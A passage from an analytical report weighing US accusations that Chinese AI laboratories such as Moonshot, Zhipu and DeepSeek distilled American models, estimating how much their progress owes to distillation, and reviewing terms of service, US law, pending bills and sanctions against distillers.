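Fine-tuning at the end of a project is much quicker. By the estimate given earlier, training V3 for one pass over the text of 16 million exchanges would have taken about 29,000 GPU hours, or 15 hours on 2,000 chips. If K3 needed ten times as much computation, the pass would still take about six days. Collecting the text needn't take long either. Anthropic's total for Moonshot averages 250,000 exchanges a day, so a week at that rate would yield 1.75 million, more than the million examples Lambert considers a realistic fine-tuning set. If MiniMax could redirect its traffic to a new Claude model within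 a day, Moonshot could presumably do the same.

So Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in the last stage of K3's training, but they can hardly account for most of K3's ability. For the same reason, the industry experts cited by Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, doubted that Fable could have been the main source. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claimed that Moonshot was already evaluating K3 internally in April or May. If true, this would be equally consistent with Moonshot adding Fable data late and with it using none.

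The case is more puzzling because Anthropic says in its own report that only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model. According to Infobae, Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills, found its defences too difficult and turned to Opus 4.6 instead. If that was the one case, Anthropic didn't include Moonshot's alleged use of Fable, its own model, although the White House had made that accusation seven weeks earlier. There could be innocent reasons for this. The report covers a selection of notable cases, and Moonshot may have reached Fable through a reseller or cloud platform whose traffic Anthropic couldn't link to Moonshot.

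OpenAI's accusation adds little to the case about K3. The activity OpenAI describes peaked more than a week after Moonshot unveiled the model, so most of it could have helped only a later version or a different model.

Moonshot denied in July that K3 was the product of distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Moonshot's denial would be more informative if the company said whether any of K3's training data came from Claude, because a developer could train a model on some distilled data and still honestly deny that the model was the product of distillation.

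Moonshot may also have learned a good deal from older Claude models. Anthropic had accused it of collecting 3.4 million exchanges by February, and the agencies list Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 among the models it distilled. Those models came out early enough to contribute to much more of K3's development, so an accusation based on them would fit the dates far better than the White House's does.

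### What outsiders can check

| Accusation | What it best supports | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI against DeepSeek, 2025 and February 2026 | DeepSeek employees used OpenAI's models through intermediaries | Very little, since OpenAI summarised an internal review |
| Google, February 2026 | Someone queried Gemini systematically | Nothing about who it was |
| Anthropic against three laboratories, February 2026 | The laboratories controlled the accounts, and MiniMax probably trained on the answers | Whether MiniMax's releases fit the timing |
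| White House against Moonshot, July 2026 | Moonshot may have used Fable 5 late in K3's training | The release dates |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 | Six companies collected answers for training | Whether the listed teachers existed at the time |
| Anthropic against seven laboratories, September 2026 | Laboratories used Claude on a large scale, and some trained on the answers | Some of the forwarding, if customers kept their conversations |
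| OpenAI against people linked to Moonshot, September 2026 | Someone tried to extract protected text | That extraction was once possible, but not who attempted it |
| House committees, November 2026 | Officials find the earlier accusations convincing | The public sources, but not the classified annex |

These eight confirmations are not all independent, and several of the accusations could rest on the same records. Anthropic shares its technical findings with the authorities and with other AI companies, the agencies may have used them, and the House committees drew on the agencies' advisory. The agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic is stronger evidence than the number of official documents, because the two companies have separate records of their own customers and each has accused both DeepSeek and Moonshot.

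The accusers, OpenAI and Anthropic, also have interests in the matter. They compete with the companies they accuse, some of which give their models away, and Anthropic presents distillation as a further reason for the chip export restrictions it already supported. Companies with such interests might still report their records accurately, but they have less reason to look hard for harmless explanations. An independent auditor could examine samples of the logs under a confidentiality agreement and confirm or correct the attribution without revealing how the company detects distillers.

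If a model's weights are public, outside researchers can also compare its phrasing and mistakes with those of the alleged teacher. A close resemblance would suggest distillation, but it wouldn't prove that the developer had queried the teacher, since the student may have picked it up from AI-written text on the web. A developer can also rewrite the teacher's answers to remove their style before training on them, so a lack of resemblance doesn't rule out distillation.

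### Replies from China

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American allegations on 9 September, the day after the advisory. It said they had no basis in fact or law, as Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于"蒸馏"训练* (2026) reports. It also said distillation is a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The Chinese government had answered earlier accusations by attributing the country's progress to domestic research, investment and international cooperation.

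The accusers accept the ministry's point about the technique but object to the concealment, the scale and the lack of permission. The ministry's claim that the accusations lack proof is stronger, because the accusers have kept most of their records private. Its general denial would be more persuasive if the ministry explained the accounts that Anthropic traced to particular researchers.

DeepSeek's research partly answers the oldest accusation, that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models. The experiment described earlier, on a Qwen model older than OpenAI's first reasoning model, supports DeepSeek's account of how R1 could have learned to reason without OpenAI's traces. The experiment can't show whether DeepSeek used OpenAI's answers elsewhere, for example in the fine-tuning data for V3.

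### Evidence from the distillers themselves

Statements by people who did the training are better evidence than a provider's inferences from its logs. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents in search of such statements. One project it described was the Shanghai Jiao Tong University work mentioned earlier, for which the teacher model, the data and the student model are all known. Chinese developers have also asked their regulator where ordinary use ends, which they would be unlikely to do if organised collection were rare.

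This shows that Chinese developers train on American models' answers. But a university project that adds selected skills to an existing model is far smaller than what the agencies describe, and it isn't evidence of how Moonshot made K3 or DeepSeek made R1.

Americans also train on Chinese models' answers, in some cases openly. Bespoke Labs, for example, published its collection of R1's reasoning traces for training. DeepSeek had released R1 under a licence that permits distillation.

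The clearest admission of distilling a competitor's closed model comes from an American developer. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Because he is well placed to know and the admission was against his company's interest, it is stronger evidence of training on a rival's outputs than anything the accusers have published about a named Chinese laboratory. His remark that AI companies generally do this to one another is weaker evidence, since it also served to excuse xAI. His admission also didn't establish how much any of xAI's Grok models gained from OpenAI's answers.

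## How much of the followers' progress comes from distillation?

Distillation probably saves Chinese developers months of work and a lot of computation, mostly in post-training. The public evidence doesn't support the claim that most of their progress comes from it, and no outsider can calculate an exact share.

American officials give distillation the most credit. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' model development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. In the same investigation, which Khaleej Times carried, two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot attributes Kimi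 K3's gains to changes in its architecture, according to VOA.

Independent analysts are mostly more cautious than the officials about how much distillation contributes. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that Chinese progress would continue without much harm if American companies cut off access entirely. His company, Zyphra, also trains on other models' outputs, so he knows the technique from the inside and may have some interest in defending it. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he wouldn't call distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese laboratories' post-training. Wildeford and Bearman want Washington to sanction the distillers, but even they describe the amount of capability transferred as "unclear and disputed" in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, and they accept that Chinese companies make advances of their own.

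*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, comes closest to quantifying distillation's contribution. Epoch guesses that distillation lets a developer get close to a leading model's broad capabilities with several times less computation. That would only partly make up for Anthropic's advantage in computing power, on which it spent more than ten times as much in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

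If each doubling of computation improves a model by about the same amount, a saving by a factor s closes this much of a tenfold gap:

share of the gap closed = ln s / ln 10

A twofold saving closes 30 per cent of the gap, a threefold saving 48 per cent and a fivefold saving 70 per cent. On these assumptions, distillation could account for a large part of how close the followers are to the leaders, but much less of what their models can do overall, since most of that comes from pretraining.

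Epoch calls the evidence for a several-fold saving from distillation patchy. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one part of the method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. In another of Epoch's examples, people preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only 56 per cent of the time, although the smaller model does noticeably worse on tests that require a lot of knowledge.

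### Enough text for post-training

The agencies' argument from scale is easier to assess in tokens than in exchanges. The table converts Anthropic's exchange counts to tokens, using Lambert's figure of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, and compares the totals with Olmo 3's 20 billion tokens.

| Laboratory and period | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens | Multiple of Olmo 3's set |
|---|---|---|---|
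| DeepSeek, up to February 2026 | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | 0.1–0.2 |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 121–303 billion | 6–15 |
| Moonshot, up to February | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 2–4 |
| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | 230–575 billion | 12–29 |
| MiniMax, up to February | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 7–16 |
| Zhipu, June and July | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 2–4 |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 1,510–3,775 billion | 76–189 |

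Lambert thinks a set ten times the size of Olmo 3's is very reasonable, and that the amount MiniMax and Moonshot had collected by February could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Zhipu's total would also be enough for an ordinary fine-tuning set. Alibaba's total is far larger than fine-tuning normally needs, and equals 4 to 10 per cent of all Qwen3's training text. Alibaba could have used that much in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning when the model continues to learn from selected text. Beren thinks teacher data is especially useful at that stage.

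DeepSeek's February total is harder to interpret. Lambert expected it to have a negligible effect on the company's next model, because the requests looked like a small team's experiments with grading and politically sensitive questions. But Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used only about 4 billion tokens to distill R1 into smaller models. A mixture of small experiments would probably teach a model much less than those well-chosen tokens did.

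All the token totals may greatly overstate the amount of distinct text in work with agents, because an agent usually resends the whole record of its session with each new request. If a session grows steadily to 20,000 tokens over 50 requests, the requests average about 10,000 tokens and total 500,000, but only 20,000 of those tokens are distinct text. If all of Moonshot's 230 billion tokens followed that pattern, they would contain about 9 billion tokens of distinct text. Some of the traffic also served customers or the laboratories' own programmers. But the counts include only what Anthropic detected on its own service, and the laboratories allegedly used other American models too.

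So most of these laboratories probably had enough teacher data for a serious fine-tuning stage. But having enough data doesn't show that it caused most of their progress, which is what the agencies suggest. A laboratory may collect data in bulk because it is cheap, and then find that much of it doesn't help. The largest totals also date from May to July 2026, so they can't explain how Chinese models had come close to American ones before then.

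### What a teacher's answers cannot supply

A follower can learn almost nothing from a teacher's text about how the teacher's developer designed the network or made thousands of chips work together. It has to work these things out itself or learn them from other people's research. Epoch cites two of DeepSeek's inventions as evidence of strong research. Multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs while it writes by storing a compressed record of the earlier text. Group relative policy optimisation reduces the computation needed for reinforcement learning. It scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem, so no second model has to estimate how well the student should do.

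Zhipu and Moonshot also credit their models' designs. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion. Like Moonshot's explanation of K3, this is a company's account of its own product, and no outsider has separated the effect of the design from that of the data. Design and distillation could both contribute, because a better architecture gets more out of any training data, including a teacher model's answers.

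Beren mainly argues that the largest recent gains come from reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts, where the main obstacles are engineering ones. Developers need a wide variety of tasks, verifiers that don't make too many mistakes, and safeguards against students that find ways to score well without solving the tasks. They also have to keep training stable when some attempts come from a slightly older version of the student. Lambert similarly concludes from the Chinese laboratories' published research that they have excellent systems for reinforcement learning.

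Teacher data mainly helps reinforcement learning get started, and developers can replace it with other methods. In its R1 project, DeepSeek trained one model by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without any worked examples first. For harder cases, Beren suggests having the student make many attempts, train on the best ones and repeat. Developers could also pay Chinese experts for demonstrations, just as American developers pay experts through companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor.

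These arguments show that a capable lab could make progress without a teacher model, but not that it could progress as quickly. Beren concedes that DeepSeek's model was less efficient to train and behaved a little oddly, and that repeated self-training uses more compute, which Chinese labs are short of. Distillation may therefore save months even if it isn't necessary.

Followers also learn from leaders without using their models' outputs. Epoch points out that several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes with several times less computation. Researchers move between companies and talk to each other, and once competitors know that something works, they know where to invest. Similarly, in biology, a small academic team that knew only the general design of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, came close to its performance within seven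 months.

Alibaba allegedly also used Claude for architecture research and, according to Infobae, for reinforcement learning environments. This isn't distillation either, so an estimate of distillation's share of the followers' progress shouldn't include it. Blocking the collection of training data wouldn't necessarily stop it.

The followers evidently still do a lot of research. Epoch found that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computation on experiments than on their final training runs. Some of those experiments may test how best to use teacher data, but laboratories that could simply copy a finished model would hardly need so many. Published methods are limited evidence, though, because a developer can describe its architecture in detail and leave out where its fine-tuning data came from.

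### Why a steady lag fits both explanations

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had earlier measured the gap at three months and about 7 points. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but the two groups aren't identical. In a separate analysis, Epoch found that Chinese models of all kinds have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

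A steady lag is consistent with the followers depending on the leaders, though it may not prove it. If a laboratory needs four months to collect a new teacher model's answers, train on them and test the result, its models will always be about four months behind, however fast the leaders move.

But a follower that never distils can also stay a constant distance behind. Suppose the leader's effective computation, which includes gains from better methods, grows by a factor g each year, and the follower always has 1/k as much. The follower reaches the leader's present level after

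lag in years = ln k / ln g

If k and g both stay at 10, the lag stays at one year. If distillation then saves the follower a factor of four, the effective gap falls to 2.5 and the lag to about 4.8 months, where it again stays constant. These numbers are invented, but they show that the same lag can result from complete dependence on distillation, partial dependence or none. Epoch tentatively guesses that the capability gap has stayed roughly constant because the overall gap in computing power has too.

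Changes in the gap are slightly more informative. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington policy organisation SCSP, gives approximate values read from an Epoch chart. The Chinese frontier was about 26 points behind in September 2023, about 3 behind in January 2025, when R1 came out, and about 9 behind in November 2025. The gap tripled over those last ten months, when, by the agencies' account, more Chinese companies took up distillation. That doesn't fit well with distillation being the main cause of convergence. But American companies were also improving quickly, and the gap might have grown more without distillation. SCSP, which supports action against distillation, warns that convergence alone doesn't show that distillation caused it.

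The index may also make the followers look closer than they are. Lambert says Chinese laboratories' approach to benchmarks has this effect. The lag also depends on the skill being tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* notes that open-weight models trailed by about seven months in a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. If part of the apparent progress comes from preparing for benchmarks, there is less real progress for distillation to explain.

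A better test is to see what happens when the supply of teacher data shrinks. If the followers depend on it completely, their progress should nearly stop once they have used up their stored data. In the example above, the lag should widen gradually from five months towards twelve. If the followers don't depend on teacher data, little should change.

### The delayed flagship of autumn 2026

Something close to this test began when Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences. Reuters reported on 26 November that Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but hadn't done so. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed the delay, but only one gave a reason, saying that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Reuters report in The Business Times, 2026).

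Boursorama's *Selon certaines sources, les restrictions américaines sur les puces électroniques*, a fuller version of the same report, cites a source who said that the safeguards had slowed Moonshot's development too. Moonshot reportedly began to collect data from Google's and Meta's models as data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to get. The switch suggests that Moonshot considered the data useful, but it also means that the defences reduced its supply without ending it.

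These accounts are the best available evidence that losing access to teacher models slows Chinese laboratories. But they come from anonymous sources, and neither specifies how much of the delay the safeguards caused. "Partly" could mean a few days or most of the delay. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, and training a model that much larger can cause many other problems. People close to a company may also prefer to blame a competitor's defences for a missed deadline.

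Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, three days before the Reuters report, so the safeguards hadn't stopped it from improving its models. The release doesn't show that Zhipu could do so without teacher data, because it would still have had the answers it collected earlier. According to Help Net Security, the American agencies say that Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by the middle of the year. GLM-5.4 might also have come out earlier, or been better, with more recent answers.

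An American restriction on computing power then complicated the comparison. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has required data centres outside the United States to obtain a licence if they provide Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Chinese laboratories had been renting advanced chips abroad because they couldn't freely import them. Operators that already provided the service have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

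The rule can hardly explain why a model due in November was late, since it took effect in the second half of that month and let existing suppliers continue for a time. But some customers or suppliers may have reacted early. The Information reported that Moonshot had cancelled a $150 million contract for advanced Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre. The two causes are much harder to separate for later delays. Reuters' source on Zhipu expects the rule to push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or beyond.

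### Post-training first, pretraining later

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that defences against distillation are likely to affect some laboratories sooner than limits on overseas computing, because the defences affect post-training for intermediate releases. He expects the computing limits to mainly affect the large pretraining runs that new flagship models require.

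Developers pretrain a base model first, then improve it with post-training. Between flagships, a laboratory can improve its existing base model with new post-training data, so a shortage of good teacher answers can affect a release due within weeks. Pretraining needs little from a teacher but occupies many chips for months. A laboratory that loses those chips can keep improving its current base model for a while, but its next flagship will be late.

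Zhipu's releases fit Chan's distinction only partly. The intermediate GLM-5.4 came out, but the flagship, GLM-5.5, was late. Stored teacher data could explain this, and a flagship also needs post-training before release, so the safeguards could have delayed GLM-5.5 at that last stage. But Reuters' source indicated that GLM-5.5's training was still unfinished in November, without saying which part remained, so a problem in pretraining is also possible.

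Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the company expects this six-month interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, and that K4 might not appear until about mid-2027. Nobody has offered a comparable figure for losing access to the models it distills from. This may mean that the company considers computing power the greater constraint, but one anonymous source's forecast isn't enough to establish that.

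The overseas rule affects some laboratories more than others, which could eventually help separate its effect from that of losing teacher data. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the industry, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems around its processors. If Zhipu and DeepSeek fell behind as much as Moonshot and Alibaba, that would be evidence that the cause was the loss of teacher data rather than the overseas rule. But Zhipu and DeepSeek could also be slowed by Huawei's systems, which may prove unreliable in long training runs.

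## What can terms of service and law do about it?

Terms of service let a provider close a distiller's account, but they give the provider little power over a laboratory in China and almost none over someone who buys the model's answers second-hand. American law has no specific ban on distillation, and laws on copyright, trade secrets and hacking are poorly suited to it. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed penalties for foreign distillers, but none had passed.

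### What the terms forbid and whom they bind

OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training a competing system without permission, according to the Reuters investigation in Khaleej Times. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, which covers complaints by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reports that AI companies tolerate distillation for smaller, less advanced systems, but that their terms forbid using it to replicate a leading model without authorisation.

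A lot depends on what counts as competing. A company that releases a general chatbot clearly competes with Anthropic, but a manufacturer that fine-tunes a small model to sort fault reports hardly does. A start-up that trains a specialised coding assistant could count as a competitor or not, depending on the wording of the contract it accepted.

Anthropic also bars access from China, whatever the customer does with the answers. In its February accusation, which Fortune (2026) quotes, Anthropic cited violations of both its terms of service and its "regional access restrictions". The regional ban is easier to enforce, because Anthropic only has to show where the customer is, not that anyone trained a model.

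Some open-weight developers permit distillation in advance, as DeepSeek did with R1. But a developer's later models may come with stricter terms. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee on China report that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

A contract binds only those who agreed to it. Tiwari (2026) explains in *Learning or Extraction?* (Berkeley Technology Law Journal) that a competitor may not breach any contract if it sends its queries through an intermediary or buys answers from a data broker. SenseTime, for example, allegedly bought Claude transcripts from vendors. Foreign buyers have also acquired logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

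The provider could still pursue the customer who sold the logs, if it can find that customer and the terms forbid the sale. It could also claim that the buyer induced the customer to break the contract, but it would have to prove that the buyer knew about the ban and deliberately caused the breach.

### Four claims under American law

A provider that wants to do more than close accounts has to sue. No court appears to have ruled on distillation yet, so the table is only a rough assessment of how the main legal claims might fare against three kinds of distiller.

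| Claim | What the provider must prove | Paying customer using its own name | Laboratory using fake accounts | Buyer of transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | A valid contract, a breach and a resulting loss | Strong | Strong if the provider can identify the laboratory | Weak |
| Copyright | Ownership of a copyright, and copying of the protected work | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Trade secrets | A valuable secret, reasonable efforts to protect it, and improper acquisition | Weak | Uncertain | Uncertain |
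| Computer misuse | Access without authorisation, and a resulting loss | Weak | Plausible | Weak |

Even with a strong contract claim, the provider may struggle to prove how much it lost. If the distiller paid the list price, the provider received full payment for the answers. The real loss comes later, if the student model takes customers from the teacher, and the provider would then have to show how much of the student's success came from the distilled answers. Outsiders can't currently measure that, although a court could order the distiller to hand over its training records.

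A copyright claim fails at an earlier step, because the provider would have to own a copyright in its model's answers. In Thaler v. Perlmutter (2025), a federal appeals court held that copyright requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Tiwari concludes that nobody owns a copyright in the answers a distiller collects. An answer may still contain protected text that a person wrote, such as a customer's own program, but the provider wouldn't own that copyright.

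A court decision in favour of Anthropic could also help distillers. In Bartz v. Anthropic (2025), a federal district court in California held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, so it needed no permission from the copyright owners. The court also held that Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books was not fair use. If developers may train on copyrighted books they obtained lawfully, it is hard to see how copyright could stop them from training on text it does not protect.

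Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner keeps secret. A model's weights are secret, but a distiller never obtains them. It uses the model's answers, which the provider gives to anyone who pays. American law also generally permits reverse engineering, which means studying a lawfully obtained product to find out how it works.

Tiwari finds a possible way round this in Compulife v. Newman. The defendants hired a hacker who copied 43 million insurance quotes from Compulife's public website, and then they built a rival service. Anyone could look up a single quote, but an appeals court accepted that the whole database could be a trade secret. It reasoned in 2020 that "using a bot to collect an otherwise infeasible amount of data" could be improper, and in 2024 it confirmed that the defendants' copying was improper.

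Two differences make Compulife an imperfect precedent. Compulife's database existed before anyone copied it, but a model writes each answer on request, so it is less clear what the secret is. And the public had only implicit permission to use the website, while a paying API customer has express permission to send queries. Tiwari considers the second difference the main gap in the law.

That gap matters less for the Chinese laboratories, because they are accused of using fake accounts and evading a regional ban. A laboratory that lied to get access can hardly rely on the provider's permission. A provider's claim would be strongest where the distiller extracted hidden reasoning, since providers withhold it from all customers and take steps to protect it.

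Fake accounts also matter under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Tiwari doubts that it applies to distillation, because someone with a valid account and a paid subscription is authorised to use the system, even if their purpose breaks the terms. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) argues that the law fits fairly directly, because the laboratories deliberately used fraudulent credentials. The two assessments are compatible, since Tiwari is considering paying customers who don't disguise who they are.

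Even winning in court might not change much. Just Security points out that criminal charges against people in China would be difficult to enforce whichever law prosecutors used. A civil judgment against a Chinese company would also be difficult to enforce unless the company had property or business that an American court could reach. Contracts and lawsuits are therefore a bigger threat to an American distiller such as xAI than to DeepSeek.

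### The state of government action

The Trump administration came to a similar view of existing law. According to a Taiwanese news article (何, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, 2026), Michael Kratsios's office called foreign extraction a national security threat in memorandum NSTM-4 and concluded that the laws on hacking and trade secrets were inadequate against large-scale extraction. In April 2026, the same month as Kratsios's memorandum about Chinese proxy accounts, the administration vowed to crack down on foreign companies that exploit American models (Associated Press, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models*, 2026).

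A memorandum can direct the government's own work but can't create a new offence, which is up to Congress.

| Measure | Latest reported state |
|---|---|
| White House memorandum, April 2026 | Issued, but creates no new offence |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | A House committee approved it in April, but neither chamber has passed it |
| BLADE Act (S. 5252), also aimed at foreign distillers | Introduced in August, still in a Senate committee in November |
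| AI Cyber Defense Act | Introduced in October and referred to a House committee |
| Treasury sanctions | Threatened in July |
| Entity List designations over distillation | None by mid-October |
| House committees' joint report | Recommendations published in November, not binding |

The committee vote on H.R. 8283 was 43 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *H.R. 8283 · 119th Congress · House*, so open opposition in committee doesn't explain the bill's slow progress. But if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

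The annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades, offered a quicker route into law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers circulated possible additions to the bill in November, including parts of the BLADE Act. But in early December congressional leaders approved three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, which mentions neither distillation bill. The final text wasn't yet public, but Congress seemed more willing to restrict computing power than distillation.

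The AI Cyber Defense Act is much milder than the other two bills. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, it would have NIST, the government's standards institute, agree with the industry on a definition of distillation attacks and publish voluntary advice on preventing them.

### How H.R. 8283 would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, targets "model extraction attacks", meaning the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The querying must also do at least one of three things: get round access controls such as a regional ban, use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or break terms that specifically prohibit training on the model's outputs.

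Under the bill, officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume and pattern, from coordination between accounts, or from a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic's case against MiniMax in February relied on this kind of evidence. The government would not have to show directly that a laboratory trained on the answers.

The State Department would have 180 days to determine which foreign entities had carried out such attacks or run networks of fraudulent accounts. It would then publish a list of the attackers. The Commerce Department and other agencies would vote on whether to add offenders to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign companies. That vote would be required only for attacks after the State Department's first assessment, so the campaigns of 2026 would not automatically lead to one. The president could also block offenders'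 property in the United States, including for earlier attacks.

The bill doesn't clearly cover a laboratory that buys finished transcripts. It defines an attack in terms of querying, which the buyer may have left to others, and an account network in terms of selling access, which a transcript vendor may not do. If the laboratory commissioned the queries, officials could say it directed the attack. It would be harder to apply the bill to a laboratory that only bought existing logs.

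The bill also doesn't cover American distillers. Tiwari criticises both H.R. 8283 and the BLADE Act for leaving them out, and proposes a law against systematic, large-scale extraction meant to replicate a competitor's model, whatever the distiller's nationality. The proposed law would not restrict research, compatibility testing or benchmarking.

The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that the bill would require the equivalent of five full-time staff and cost $35 million up to 2031. It expects the bill to affect "very few additional people and entities". The bill could still matter, because only a handful of laboratories can distil on the scale that worries US policymakers.

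### Sanctions and the Entity List

The administration can punish foreign laboratories without a new law. On 23 July, the day after Kratsios accused Moonshot over Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounts to theft of intellectual property.

American companies need a licence to send goods, software or technology to a company on the Entity List, and the government will probably refuse one. To list a company, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that its activities threaten national security or foreign policy interests. This standard is far lower than a court would require, and officials can use evidence they never publish. Just Security argues that the evidence against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax meets it.

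Political caution has been a bigger obstacle than lack of evidence. An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the list in 2025, but the administration held off to avoid a conflict with Beijing, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that the administration had still listed nobody over distillation by mid-October 2026. It added seven companies in November, but they were the data centre operator Megaspeed and six other firms from Southeast Asia.

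Zhipu's experience suggests that a listing alone wouldn't stop distillation. The United States put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, yet Anthropic accuses the company of distilling Claude in June and July 2026. The House committees report that an American developer found Zhipu's newest open-weight model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building complete cyber exploits. But Zhipu wasn't listed for distillation, so it couldn't expect to get off the list by stopping. A listing might work better if the government promised to lift it once a laboratory stopped distilling.

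A listing may also have little immediate effect. It would mainly end DeepSeek's or Moonshot's chance of buying Nvidia's H200 chips legally, but Nvidia has already stopped selling those chips to China. Laboratories can also use chips in other countries or set up new subsidiaries, which Just Security says some listed Chinese technology companies have done within weeks.

Just Security therefore proposes increasing pressure in stages. After the listings, the president would bar American cloud companies from providing the laboratories with computing power for training, and would sanction individual executives, researchers and operators of proxy networks. If the laboratories continued, he would block all their property and transactions under American control. Sanctions on proxy operators are the most useful part of this plan, because they would reach the intermediaries that let laboratories avoid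 a contract with the model provider.

The House committees have made similar recommendations. The China committee's April report recommended treating model extraction as industrial espionage, referring cases to the Justice Department, and considering DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for the Entity List. The joint November report again called for penalizing illicit extraction, and also for better sharing of threat information and an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models.

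### Did American developers do the same?

American AI companies trained their own models on vast amounts of other people's work, often without asking. In December 2025 a group of writers sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Perplexity, alleging that the companies had trained on pirated books (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers*, 2025). Units of Sony Music and Warner Music sued Anthropic in August 2026 over what they called one of the largest thefts of intellectual property in history (Axios, *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property*, 2026). When Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories in February, Elon Musk called it "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

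Just Security replies that the Chinese laboratories used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that American courts can hold American companies responsible for infringing copyright. It adds that the government has a national security interest in keeping these capabilities from the Chinese military, regardless of how the American companies behaved.

The security argument answers the objection for government action, but it doesn't justify the companies in calling distillation theft. Just Security itself accepts that American developers often collected web pages in ways that may have violated the websites' terms. If breaking terms of service to gather training data is theft, those developers may have committed it too.

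The Bartz decision suggests a more consistent standard, in which training on someone else's material can be acceptable but how the developer obtained it still matters. By that standard, using fake accounts is as objectionable as using pirated books. A company that openly paid for answers and then trained on them would have broken a contract, which is a much less serious wrong.

### Research and smaller firms

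Critics of H.R. 8283 object most to its reliance on terms of service. As 何 reports, these are private contracts that differ between companies and can change often, so they make a poor basis for federal sanctions. The critics want the bill to apply only to cases involving both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want explicit protection for open-source development and safety research, and a public summary of the evidence against each listed company, so that the government doesn't simply repeat what AI companies tell it.

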